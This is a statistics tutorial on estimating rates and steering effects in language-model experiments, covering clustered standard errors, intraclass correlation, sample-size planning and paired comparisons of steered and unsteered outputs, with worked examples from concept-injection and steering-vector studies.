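The choice of prompts matters for common outcomes as well as rare ones. The formulas for intervals and trial numbers assume that every trial uses a new prompt, but many steering studies run each prompt or concept many times. Suppose a model detects injected concepts 20% of the time on average, and an experiment draws 100 outputs for each of 10 concepts. If the model detects each concept 20% of the time, the 1,000 outputs are independent and the standard error is 1.3 points. If it always detects one concept in five and never detects the others, the last 99 outputs for each concept add no information, so the experiment has only 10 independent trials and a standard error of 12.6 points. About one such experiment in nine would include no detectable concepts and record 0 detections in 1,000 outputs, and one in eight would measure a rate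 of 40% or more.

### Splitting the variance

Most experiments fall between these extremes. Let each prompt have its own rate pᵢ, with mean μ and variance σ_b² across the population of prompts. Repeated samples from one prompt vary too, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and σ_w² is the average of this over prompts. For n prompts with m samples each, the variance of the estimated rate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

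The between-prompt part comes from which prompts the experimenter drew, and the within-prompt part comes from randomness in the model's outputs. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives this split for benchmark scores and points out that extra samples don't reduce the between-prompt part, so reducing it requires more prompts.

The two variances σ_b² and σ_w² add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single trial on a randomly drawn prompt. The intraclass correlation ρ is the between-prompt share of that total:

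ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 if all prompts have the same rate and 1 if every prompt always gives the same answer. Substituting ρ into the variance gives

[μ(1 − μ) / (nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the binomial variance for nm independent trials. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

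With 100 prompts, 10 samples each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 trials give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. At a rate of 50%, the half-width is 6.0 points, compared with 3.1 for 1,000 independent trials. Drawing more samples from the same 100 prompts soon adds little precision, because the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which is 333 here.

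| Samples on each of 100 prompts | Effective trials, ρ = 0.1 | Effective trials, ρ = 0.3 | Effective trials, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 182 | 154 | 118 |
| 5 | 357 | 227 | 132 |
| 10 | 526 | 270 | 137 |
| 100 | 917 | 326 | 142 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 333 | 143 |

A fixed set of prompts therefore limits how precise an estimate can be. A half-width of 5 points at a rate of 50% requires 385 independent trials. If ρ is 0.3, reaching the equivalent of 385 takes at least 116 prompts, so 100 prompts are too few no matter how many samples are drawn from each. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. In that data, however, almost every vote had its own prompt, and allowing for clustering changed the variance by less than 0.1% in 99% of the model pairs.

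When experimenters repeat prompts, measured correlations are often well above 0.3. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for the 14 models with consistent settings. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on questions that require web search and other tools. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time. Repeated grading by a model shows the same pattern. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of one item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent judgments.

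### 50,000 trials on 500 concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into the open model Gemma3-27B and ran 100 trials on each at temperature 1. On average, the model reported an injected thought in 38.2% of trials, whether or not it named the right concept.

The rates for individual concepts ranged from 0% for silk, mirrors and irony to 97% for trees and 100% for garlic. Sixty-three concepts had no detections, and 55 had rates of 90% or more. If every concept had the same 38.2% chance of detection, about 95% of them would have had between 29 and 48 detections in 100 trials, and a concept with none would have been practically impossible.

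Treating the 50,000 trials as independent would give a standard error of √(0.382 × 0.618 / 50,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The paper avoids this mistake in its later experiments by computing intervals across concepts. It does not calculate the correct standard error for the 38.2%, but its published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

The researchers divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%. The 242 concepts above the line averaged 66.1% and the 258 below it averaged 8.8%. Even if all concepts within each group had identical rates, the variance between concepts would be

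0.484 × 0.516 × (0.661 − 0.088)² = 0.082

where 0.484 and 0.516 are the two groups' shares of the concepts. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.3 points, six times the naive figure. Differences within the groups can only raise it. The 50,000 trials are therefore worth at most about 1,440 independent ones.

These averages are the baseline of a follow-up experiment in which the researchers swapped parts of the vectors between the two groups, so they come from slightly different trials than the 38.2%. Weighted by group size, they give an overall rate of 36.5%. A further baseline gave 65.3% and 9.2%, or 36.4% overall. Both overall rates are nearly two points below 38.2%. That difference is small compared with the 57-point gap between the groups, but it makes the 1.3 an approximation.

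The main trials alone give a weaker limit. The mean detection rate was 38.2%, with 63 concepts at zero, 258 below 32% and 55 at 90% or more. Even if the remaining concepts were as close to the mean as possible, the standard error would be at least 1.0 point. It is probably about 1.5. In a comparison of training methods, the paper reports the same model's detection rate minus its false-positive rate as 38.2 ± 1.5, and the false-positive rate was zero. If the 1.5 were the half-width of a 95% interval, the standard error would be 0.8, which is below the minimum. If it is the standard error, ρ is about 0.47 and the trials are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. Ten samples per concept would have been equivalent to about 950.

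Nine tenths of the outputs therefore added very little to the precision of the overall rate. They were useful because the researchers wanted to know what distinguishes the concepts the model detects from those it misses, and for that they needed a reasonably accurate rate for each concept. A hundred samples per concept give each rate a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

The 100 trials per concept also shared a small set of prompts. Each prompt began with a trial number from 1 to 10, and the researchers drew ten samples for each number. They found that some numbers outside this range make the model report thoughts they had not injected. For example, "Trial 30" reliably produced reports of apples. Testing more concepts would make the 38.2% estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to prompts with those ten numbers.

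### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which come directly from the data and do not require a separate estimate of ρ. If y_ic is the outcome of trial i in cluster c, ȳ the overall rate and N the total number of trials, then

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (y_ic − ȳ) ]² )

The inner sum adds the deviations within one cluster. If the trials in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel before squaring. If the trials always have the same outcome, the deviations all have the same sign and the sum is large. When every prompt has the same number of samples, the formula amounts to taking the standard deviation of the per-prompt rates and dividing by √n.

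Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors on three evaluations with related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column gives the approximate ρ that each ratio implies if all clusters are the same size.

| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Implied ρ |
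|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

The correction is easy to forget. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error for repeated runs that divides by the total number of trials, as if they were independent, although the same paper later gives the correct two-part variance. Part of their data has 50 questions with 64 runs each. At the correlations they report for those questions, 0.50 to 0.71, the 3,200 runs carry as much information as 70 to 100 independent trials, so the pooled formula would make the standard error about six times too small.

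### How many samples per prompt are worth taking

Taking m samples per prompt instead of one multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. Miller recommends adding samples only until the within-prompt variance divided by m is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. In his example, prompt rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ρ is one third. Two samples per prompt then cut the variance by a third, four by a half, six by five ninths, and infinitely many by two thirds.

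Repeating each prompt helps less when most prompts nearly always give the same answer. Averaged over Zhou and colleagues' models, about 80% of the programming problems had the same result in all five runs. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14%.

When the answer is a single word, such as yes or no, Miller advises using the probability the model assigns to that word as the prompt's score instead of sampling answers. One run is then enough, because this removes all the within-prompt variance. The method does not work if the model reasons or writes a longer reply before answering.

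At temperature 0, extra samples of the same prompt add almost no information, because they repeat the first one apart from occasional numerical differences between runs. The intraclass correlation is then close to 1, so 100 samples on each of 10 prompts are equivalent to about 10 independent trials.

Lowering the temperature to reduce noise also changes the rate being measured. For example, if prompts have one-word, yes-or-no answers, a prompt that gives a yes in 30% of samples at temperature 1 never gives one at temperature 0, and a prompt that gives a yes in 70% of samples always does. The experiment then measures the share of prompts on which yes is the more likely answer, rather than how often the model says yes at temperature 1. In one of Miller's examples, prompt rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, and the average rate is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0.

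Lowering the temperature to 0 does not improve precision, even when the average stays the same. If the prompts' rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature 0 rounds each rate to 0 or 1, the between-prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 prompts, the standard error at temperature 0 is then 5 points, the same as with one sample per prompt at temperature 1. Many samples per prompt at temperature 1 would reduce it to 2.9 points. Temperature 0 is still the right setting for claims about the model at temperature 0.

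### When there are only a few prompts

Clustered standard errors need enough clusters to estimate how much the clusters differ. In the opening example, where the model always detects one concept in five and never the rest, a clustered 95% interval from 10 concepts contains the true rate only 89% of the time. Most of the failures are experiments in which all ten concepts are undetectable, so the ten rates are identical and the interval has no width. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution, 2.26 for ten clusters, does not help in these experiments because the estimated standard error is zero.

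Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of clustered questions with 3 to 100 trials in total. In small datasets, both clustered intervals and intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true rate too rarely. Their simulation is a demanding test because its settings imply an average ρ of about 0.6. Zhou and colleagues simulated a larger design, with 99 problems and five runs of each, and found that clustered intervals contained the true rate 93% to 95% of the time.

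The only method that held its stated coverage at every size in Bowyer and colleagues' test was a Bayesian **beta-binomial model**. It assumes that prompt rates follow a beta distribution, which needs only a mean μ and a concentration d:

pᵢ ~ Beta(dμ, d(1 − μ)), with ρ = 1/(d + 1)

Each prompt's count of yeses is then binomial with rate pᵢ. The program draws thousands of candidate pairs of μ and d from a prior, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and takes the interval for μ from the weighted values. With few prompts, many values of d fit the data, so uncertainty about ρ widens the interval.

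The beta distribution is an assumption, but it can fit rates that vary widely between concepts. With a mean of 38.2% and a ρ of 0.47, it predicts that about 50 of 500 concepts would have no detections in 100 trials and about 55 would have at least 90. The actual counts for Gemma3-27B were 63 and 55. Published totals can also be enough to estimate ρ under this assumption. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reported a 32% success rate, with at least one success in five samples for 70 of 150 concepts, which implies a ρ of about 0.7. Their 750 samples therefore gave about as much information about the rate as 200 independent trials.

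Mixed models also account for differences between prompts. They give each prompt its own shift in the log-odds of a yes answer and estimate how much those shifts vary. They can include several kinds of cluster at once, so they suit experiments that combine many concepts with several wordings of the question.

Resampling whole prompts requires fewer assumptions. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the experimenter redraws whole prompts, with all their samples, instead of single outcomes. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python function for this. The method is convenient when prompts have unequal numbers of samples, but it needs a reasonable number of prompts and still gives an interval of zero width if no output is a yes.

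When there are no yeses, a simple conservative approach is to count prompts instead of outputs. Zero yeses in 1,000 outputs from 10 prompts then gives a one-sided upper bound of 26%, the same as for 0 of 10. The rule of three gives 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials, but using that bound here would require ρ to be zero, and whether it is zero cannot be determined from data with no yeses.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

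So far the target has been the rate across a population of prompts, but sometimes the claim is only about the prompts tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the rate on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on all the questions that could have been in the set "generalized accuracy". The two estimates may be the same number, but their uncertainty differs.

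For a fixed set, the choice of prompts adds no error, and only the within-prompt part of the variance remains:

σ_w² / (nm)

Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets to show what happens when an interval is used to estimate the wrong rate. Each dataset was modelled on Qwen-Plus's results and had 99 problems with five runs per problem. The researchers checked how often each kind of 95% interval contained each rate.

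| Interval | Contains the population rate | Contains the rate on these 99 problems | Length in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, all runs pooled | 67% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Clustered by problem | 95% | 100% | 17.1 |
| Within-problem variance only | 35% | 94% | 4.1 |

The pooled interval is about half the correct length for the population and twice the correct length for the fixed set. For the 50,000 detection trials, the naive standard error of 0.2 points is also too small for the population and too large for the fixed set. If the ρ of 0.47 is right, the standard error is 0.16 points for those exact 500 concepts and about 1.5 points for concepts in general.

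An experimenter can ignore the between-prompt variance when the claim covers only the tested prompts. A company might test every system prompt it uses, or a team might check whether a software update changed the results on its standard test set. Statements such as "the model detects injected concepts 38% of the time" or "this vector reduces refusals" are about concepts or requests in general, so they need the wider interval that includes between-prompt variance.

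The wider interval still assumes that the prompts resemble random draws from the population. The 500 concepts were Lindsey's original 50 words plus 450 more in 20 categories, chosen by the researchers. Another team might choose other categories, and resampling these 500 concepts cannot show how much that would change the rate. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about their own test, which used the most recent problems on one website.

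Mixed models can also make the population estimate more precise. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, and in the example shown in NIST's *New Report*, the mixed model gave shorter intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did. This gain depends on the mixed model's assumptions being roughly right. The fitted variances also help show where repeated samples are most useful. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Answers to the same question were less consistent in the fallacy set, but performance varied less from one question to another, so extra samples per question would improve a population estimate more for that set.

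### Spending a fixed budget

If adding prompts takes no extra effort or money, sampling one output per prompt gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of outputs. The within-prompt variance term, σ_w²/(nm), depends only on the total number of outputs, while the between-prompt term falls with every new prompt. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-prompt variance five times the within-prompt variance. In that example, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each. Running 400 questions once each would give a standard error nearly half that of the 100-question design.

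Taking one sample per prompt also simplifies the analysis, because the trials are independent and the Wilson interval applies directly. Most concept-injection studies can do this, since new words are easy to find and a vector for each takes little computation.

Other prompts are expensive. An expert may have to write each scenario and check that it works. If a new prompt costs as much as C outputs, including the cost of grading them, the most precise design has

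m = √( C × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

samples per prompt, a formula that Zhou and colleagues give in terms of the two variances. For C = 20 and ρ = 0.3, it gives 6.8. The next table compares designs that all cost as much as 2,700 outputs.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Total outputs | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 117 | 351 | 219 |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 250 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 243 |
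| 20 | 67 | 1,340 | 200 |
| 50 | 38 | 1,900 | 121 |

The exact number matters little near the best value, so a rough estimate of ρ is enough. Two or three samples per prompt in a pilot can provide one. When Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two runs on half of their problems, the result differed from the value on the other half by about 0.1 on average, and using all five runs reduced the difference only to 0.08. This function computes the rate, its clustered standard error and ρ:

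```python
import numpy as np

def summarise(y):            # y[i, j] is 1 if sample j of prompt i is a yes
    n, m = y.shape           # m must be at least 2
    p = y.mean(axis=1)       # one rate per prompt
    se = p.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)
    within = (p * (1 - p)).mean() * m / (m - 1)
    between = max(p.var(ddof=1) - within / m, 0)
    return p.mean(), se, between / (between + within)
```

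The planning can then go as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim is about the tested prompts or a wider population. For a fixed set, run every prompt and spend the rest of the budget on repeated samples.
2. For a population, work out how many independent trials the target precision needs. For 5 points either way at a rate of 50%, that is 385.
3. If new prompts are cheap, use that many prompts with one sample each, and give each a randomly chosen wording from a varied list.
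4. If prompts are expensive, run a pilot of about 50 prompts with three samples each, estimate ρ and calculate m from the cost formula.
5. Multiply the required trials by the design effect and divide by m to get the number of prompts. With ρ = 0.3 and m = 7, the 385 trials become 154 prompts and 1,078 outputs.
6. If the budget or the supply of prompts runs out first, accept a wider interval. More samples per prompt will help only until the effective sample size approaches n/ρ.
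7. Analyse the results by prompt, and publish the number of prompts, the samples per prompt and the count of yeses for each prompt.

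## Comparing steered with unsteered outputs

The effect of steering on a rate is the difference between the steered and unsteered rates, so measuring it requires running the model without the steering vector as well. If the model says yes 42% of the time both with and without the vector, steering did not change the rate. Both rates carry sampling error, so the difference needs its own confidence interval, and estimating it usually takes more trials than estimating either rate alone.

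### Different prompts in each condition

In Lindsey's experiments, the model said it was experiencing something unusual in 20% of trials without a vector and in 42% with one. If each rate came from 50 independent trials, the Wilson intervals would be 11% to 33% and 29% to 56%. Because these intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the two rates might be equal.

The interval for the difference excludes that. Variances of independent estimates add, so for a steered rate p̂ₛ from nₛ trials and an unsteered rate p̂ᵤ from nᵤ trials it is

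(p̂ₛ − p̂ᵤ) ± 1.96 × √( p̂ₛ(1 − p̂ₛ)/nₛ + p̂ᵤ(1 − p̂ᵤ)/nᵤ )

Here the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/50 + 0.20 × 0.80/50), or 9.0 points. The difference is 22 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 40.

Checking whether the steered and unsteered intervals overlap can miss a difference because it adds the two half-widths, as if both estimates were wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. If both half-widths equal w, the intervals stop overlapping only when the observed rates differ by more than 2w, whereas the interval for the difference excludes zero once they differ by more than about 1.41w. Intervals that do not overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals do not show whether the rates differ.

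A related mistake is to compare two vectors by checking which has a "significant" effect. Suppose a second vector gives 34% in 50 trials. Its difference from the unsteered rate of 20% has an interval of −3 to 31 points, which includes zero, while the first vector's interval does not. But the first vector's rate is only 8 points higher than the second's, with an interval of −11 to 27 points, so these data don't show that either vector is better.

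With small samples or rates near 0% or 100%, the formula has the same faults as the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage for two independent samples falls far below the stated level when n is small. They note that Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, is better but missing from standard software libraries. They recommend drawing a few thousand values from each rate's updated beta distribution, subtracting them in pairs, and keeping the middle 95% of the differences, which takes a few lines of code. For 10 yeses in 50 unsteered trials and 21 in 50 steered trials, both methods give an interval of about 4 to 38 percentage points. Assuming uniform priors, the draws also give a probability of about 99% that the steered rate is higher.

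To plan such a comparison, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference δ worth detecting and the power, usually 80%. An interval excludes zero when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of trials in each condition gives

n = 7.85 × [ pₛ(1 − pₛ) + pᵤ(1 − pᵤ) ] / δ²

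where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. For 20% and 42%, this is 7.85 × 0.4036 / 0.0484, or 66 trials per condition. With 50 per condition the power is 69%, so nearly a third of such experiments would miss the effect.

| Unsteered rate | Steered rate | Trials per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 20% | 42% | 66 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,091 |
| 20% | 18% | 6,036 |
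| 1% | 3% | 766 |

The row for 20% and 18% matches the small drop in detections that Lindsey saw after letting the model talk about any concept. With 50 trials per condition, the interval for that change runs from −17 to 13 points, so the true rate could have fallen by most of its value.

### The same prompts in both conditions

Most steering studies run each prompt twice, once with the vector and once without. This paired design allows a comparison prompt by prompt. Suppose 100 prompts give these counts:

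| | Steered: yes | Steered: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: yes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Unsteered: no | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The rates are again 20% and 42%. The answer changed to the target on 30 prompts and away from it on 8. The model gave the same answer both times on the other 62 prompts, which contribute nothing to the difference.

Score each prompt +1 if it flipped towards the target, −1 if it flipped away and 0 otherwise. With b flips towards and c away among n prompts, the average score is (b − c)/n, or 22 points here. Its standard error follows from the variance of the scores:

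SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

This gives a standard error of √((0.38 − 0.0484)/100) = 5.8 points and an interval from 11 to 33 points. Treating the runs as separate samples of 100 would give a wider interval, from 9.5 to 34.5. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts tend to get a yes with or without steering, and the subtraction cancels that tendency.

The size of the gain depends on the flips away from the target, which the two totals do not reveal. All of the following results have an unsteered rate of 20% and a steered rate of 42%:

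| Yes in both | Flipped towards | Flipped away | No in both | Half-width, 100 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 0 | 58 | 8.1 points | 28 |
| 12 | 30 | 8 | 50 | 11.3 points | 54 |
| 8 | 34 | 12 | 46 | 12.6 points | 67 |
| 0 | 42 | 20 | 38 | 14.8 points | 93 |

In the third row, pairing brings no benefit. In the fourth, every prompt that got a yes without the vector gets a no with it, and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one. The paired interval is the correct one, because the unpaired formula would understate the error. Readers can't tell which of these rows applies from the two rates alone, so a paper should publish all four counts.

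### McNemar's test and the Bonett–Price interval

If the vector had no effect on the overall rate, a prompt that flipped would be equally likely to have flipped in either direction. Quinn McNemar's test, from 1947, compares the flips with tosses of a fair coin. Its usual statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

which is 22²/38 = 12.7 here. Values above 3.84, the square of 1.96, count as significant at the 5% level.

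With few flips, it is better to use the binomial distribution directly. The chance that 38 fair tosses split 30 to 8 or more unevenly is 0.0005. This exact test is cautious. Its false-alarm rate is usually well below 5% because the count can take only whole values. The "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.0003. In simulations by Arawjo, the exact test detected real differences 28% of the time and the mid-p test 33%. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate averaged 2% but reached 8% in the worst combination of settings.

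A test doesn't give the size of the effect, and the simple paired interval collapses to a single point if no prompt flips. Douglas Bonett and Robert Price fixed this much as Agresti and Coull fixed the Wald interval. They add one imaginary flip in each direction:

b̃ = (b + 1)/(n + 2), c̃ = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

(b̃ − c̃) ± 1.96 × √( [ b̃ + c̃ − (b̃ − c̃)² ] / (n + 2) )

With 30 flips in one direction and 8 in the other among 100 prompts, the interval for the difference is 10.2 to 33.0 points. With no flips among 50 prompts, it is −5.3 to 5.3 points, so 50 unchanged answers don't rule out a difference of 5 points in either direction.

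The Bayesian alternative from Bowyer and colleagues models both runs at once. Each prompt gets two normally distributed scores, one per condition, and each answer is a yes if its score is above zero. The unknowns are the two rates and the correlation between the scores. The program estimates them by weighted random draws, as in the beta-binomial model for clustered trials, with 10,000 draws from a prior that favours positive correlations. In their tests the normal approximation and the bootstrap did much worse on small paired datasets. Arawjo later added Bonett–Price to the comparison, using simulated yes-or-no data with 15 to 100 prompts and some deliberately lopsided patterns of flips:

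| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average length in points | False alarms | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price for its better worst case, fewer false alarms and speed. The first reason is thin. Each combination had 300 simulated experiments, so the two worst-case figures have standard errors of nearly 2 points and differ by less than 3. Both methods also keep false alarms well under 5%, and the Bayesian one finds somewhat more real effects. It deteriorates above about 125 prompts, however, probably because few of the 10,000 random draws fit a larger dataset closely. Bonett–Price has no such limit and needs only arithmetic, which makes it the more practical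 default:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import binom

def compare_paired(n, towards, away, z=1.96):
    b, c = (towards + 1) / (n + 2), (away + 1) / (n + 2)
    half = z * sqrt((b + c - (b - c)**2) / (n + 2))
    k, flips = min(towards, away), towards + away
    mid_p = 2 * binom.cdf(k, flips, 0.5) - binom.pmf(k, flips, 0.5)
    return b - c - half, b - c + half, mid_p

print(compare_paired(100, 30, 8))   # 0.102, 0.330, 0.0003
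```

The function takes one output per prompt in each condition. If each prompt has several outputs per condition, the experimenter can subtract each prompt's unsteered rate from its steered rate and treat the n differences as independent.

### Three meanings of "flip rate"

The same table of 100 prompts supports three different figures, and any of them might appear in a paper as the flip rate.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
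|---|---|---|---|
| Flips among all prompts | (30 + 8)/100 | 38% | 29% to 48% |
| Flips among prompts that could flip towards the target | 30/80 | 37.5% | 28% to 48% |
| Net change | (30 − 8)/100 | 22 points | 10 to 33 points |

The first two nearly agree here by coincidence. If a model already gave the target answer on 90 of 100 prompts and the vector flipped 9 of the remaining 10, the flip rate would be 9% of all prompts or 90% of those that could flip. The 90% figure is suited to measuring how strongly the vector acts on resistant prompts. However, its denominator depends on the model's unsteered behaviour, so two models with the same rate may have been measured on quite different prompts.

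Denominators vary in neighbouring research too. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) compared 18 papers related to whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. One measure covered only cases where a hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Another covered only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and others used every output. These rates describe different populations, even where the experiments look alike.

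### Flips without any steering

Sampled outputs flip on their own. If a prompt gets a yes with probability p, two independent unsteered runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for p = 0.2 and 50% for p = 0.5. Averaged over prompts with mean rate μ and intraclass correlation ρ, the expected share of spontaneous flips is

2(1 − ρ) × μ(1 − μ)

Even if steering has no effect, one steered and one unsteered sample from the same prompt will sometimes differ by chance. At a mean rate of 20%, they differ on an expected 32% of prompts if every prompt has the same rate, 22% if the correlation between samples from the same prompt (ρ) is 0.3, and 10% if ρ is 0.7. A steering paper that reports flips on 22% of prompts may therefore have measured only sampling noise.

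Counting only the prompts that got a no without steering still includes spontaneous flips in the success rate. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of a yes and the vector does nothing. About 80 of 100 prompts get a no in the unsteered run, and about 16 of those get a yes in the steered run, so steering appears to succeed 20% of the time. Of the three quantities, only the net change averages zero when steering has no effect, because spontaneous flips go equally often in both directions.

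A second unsteered run on the same prompts directly measures how often answers flip without steering. Suppose the two unsteered runs disagree on 22 of 100 prompts, 11 in each direction. The steered run's 30 flips towards the target are then far more than chance produces. Its 8 flips away from the target are no evidence that the vector pushed any answer the wrong way, since 11 answers changed from yes to no without it.

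Subtracting 22 from 38 would not give the number of flips that steering caused, though. A vector that raises a prompt's rate from 50% to 100% has a large effect, yet the prompt's chance of flipping is 50% with or without the vector. Evaluations should report the spontaneous rate beside the flip rate for comparison, and use the net change to test whether steering works.

Pan and Pan sometimes got different responses to the same request even at temperature 0, and they kept the first completed one. Evaluators can check for this variation with little compute by repeating a few dozen unsteered prompts.

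### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can produce a positive net change even if it backfires on a minority of prompts. A single flip away from the target doesn't show which prompts these are, because sampling noise can also cause a flip. Detecting a drop in one prompt's rate from 60% to 30% with 80% power takes about 40 samples in each condition. Researchers have mostly avoided taking this many samples by using multiple-choice questions and comparing the scores (logits) that the model assigns to the two answers, which have no sampling noise.

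Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of how reliably steering vectors work, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with 40 datasets, mostly questions about a model's personality and attitudes. They ran each test question at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the target answer's score minus the other answer's score each time, and fitted a straight line to the seven values. A negative slope means that increasing the steering strength tends to lower the target answer's score relative to the other answer's. They call questions with a negative slope anti-steerable. Every dataset had some, and in several datasets they made up almost half of the questions.

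The answer format was part of the cause. Whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", often predicted how well steering worked on a question, even though the training questions were balanced between the options. The label that steering worked better on differed between datasets, so no simple correction would remove the bias.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets with 500 test questions each. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt and compared the answer scores at a steering strength of 1 with those of the unsteered model. All seven kinds moved the average score in the intended direction, but the scores for about a third of the questions moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. With 500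 questions, the 95% confidence interval for each dataset's share has a half-width of at most 4.4 points, so sampling error cannot explain that spread.

In the datasets with few wrong-way questions, the activation differences from individual training questions pointed in similar directions, so their average represented them well. Braun reaches a similar conclusion in a thesis on why reliability varies, attributing the failures to the method itself, which adds one fixed direction for every prompt even when the model represents the behaviour in a more complicated way.

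These shares count every question whose score difference moved the wrong way, even if the answer didn't flip. A question whose score difference moves from −3.0 to −3.2 counts as anti-steerable, but the probability of the target answer only falls from 4.7% to 3.9%. A vector that nudged each question slightly at random would also push about half of them the wrong way. In datasets with shares near 50%, the vectors may therefore be ineffective more often than harmful. The evidence of harm is stronger where Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of questions, one with clearly negative slopes.

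The term "anti-steerable" varies in meaning. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) applies it to about a quarter of its prompts because their scores hardly move at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the outputs were often incoherent or off-topic. For someone choosing a vector, a prompt whose score hardly moves is a much smaller concern than one whose score moves in the opposite direction.

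### Power for a paired evaluation

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts that covers both yes-or-no answers and continuous scores:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the first factor is again 7.85. K_A and K_B are the numbers of samples per prompt in the two conditions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average within-prompt variances. ω² is the variance across prompts of the true effect, which is the change in a prompt's underlying rate. It is zero if steering raises every prompt's rate by the same amount, and large if steering raises the rate for some prompts and lowers it for others.

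With one yes-or-no output per prompt and condition, the bracketed term equals the total share of flips minus δ². In the 100-prompt example, this is 0.38 − 0.0484 = 0.3316, so 54 prompts are needed. If the answers in the two conditions are unrelated, the bracketed term becomes pₛ(1 − pₛ) + pᵤ(1 − pᵤ), and the formula gives 66 trials per condition, the same as for the unpaired design.

σ_A², the variance for the unsteered model, is half the share of prompts on which two unsteered runs disagree. If they disagree on 22% of prompts, σ_A² is 0.11. Assuming the same figure for steered outputs leaves about 0.11 for ω². Taking five samples per condition would then reduce the requirement from 54 prompts to 26 but raise the number of outputs from 108 to 260, so it is worth doing only if prompts are hard to obtain.

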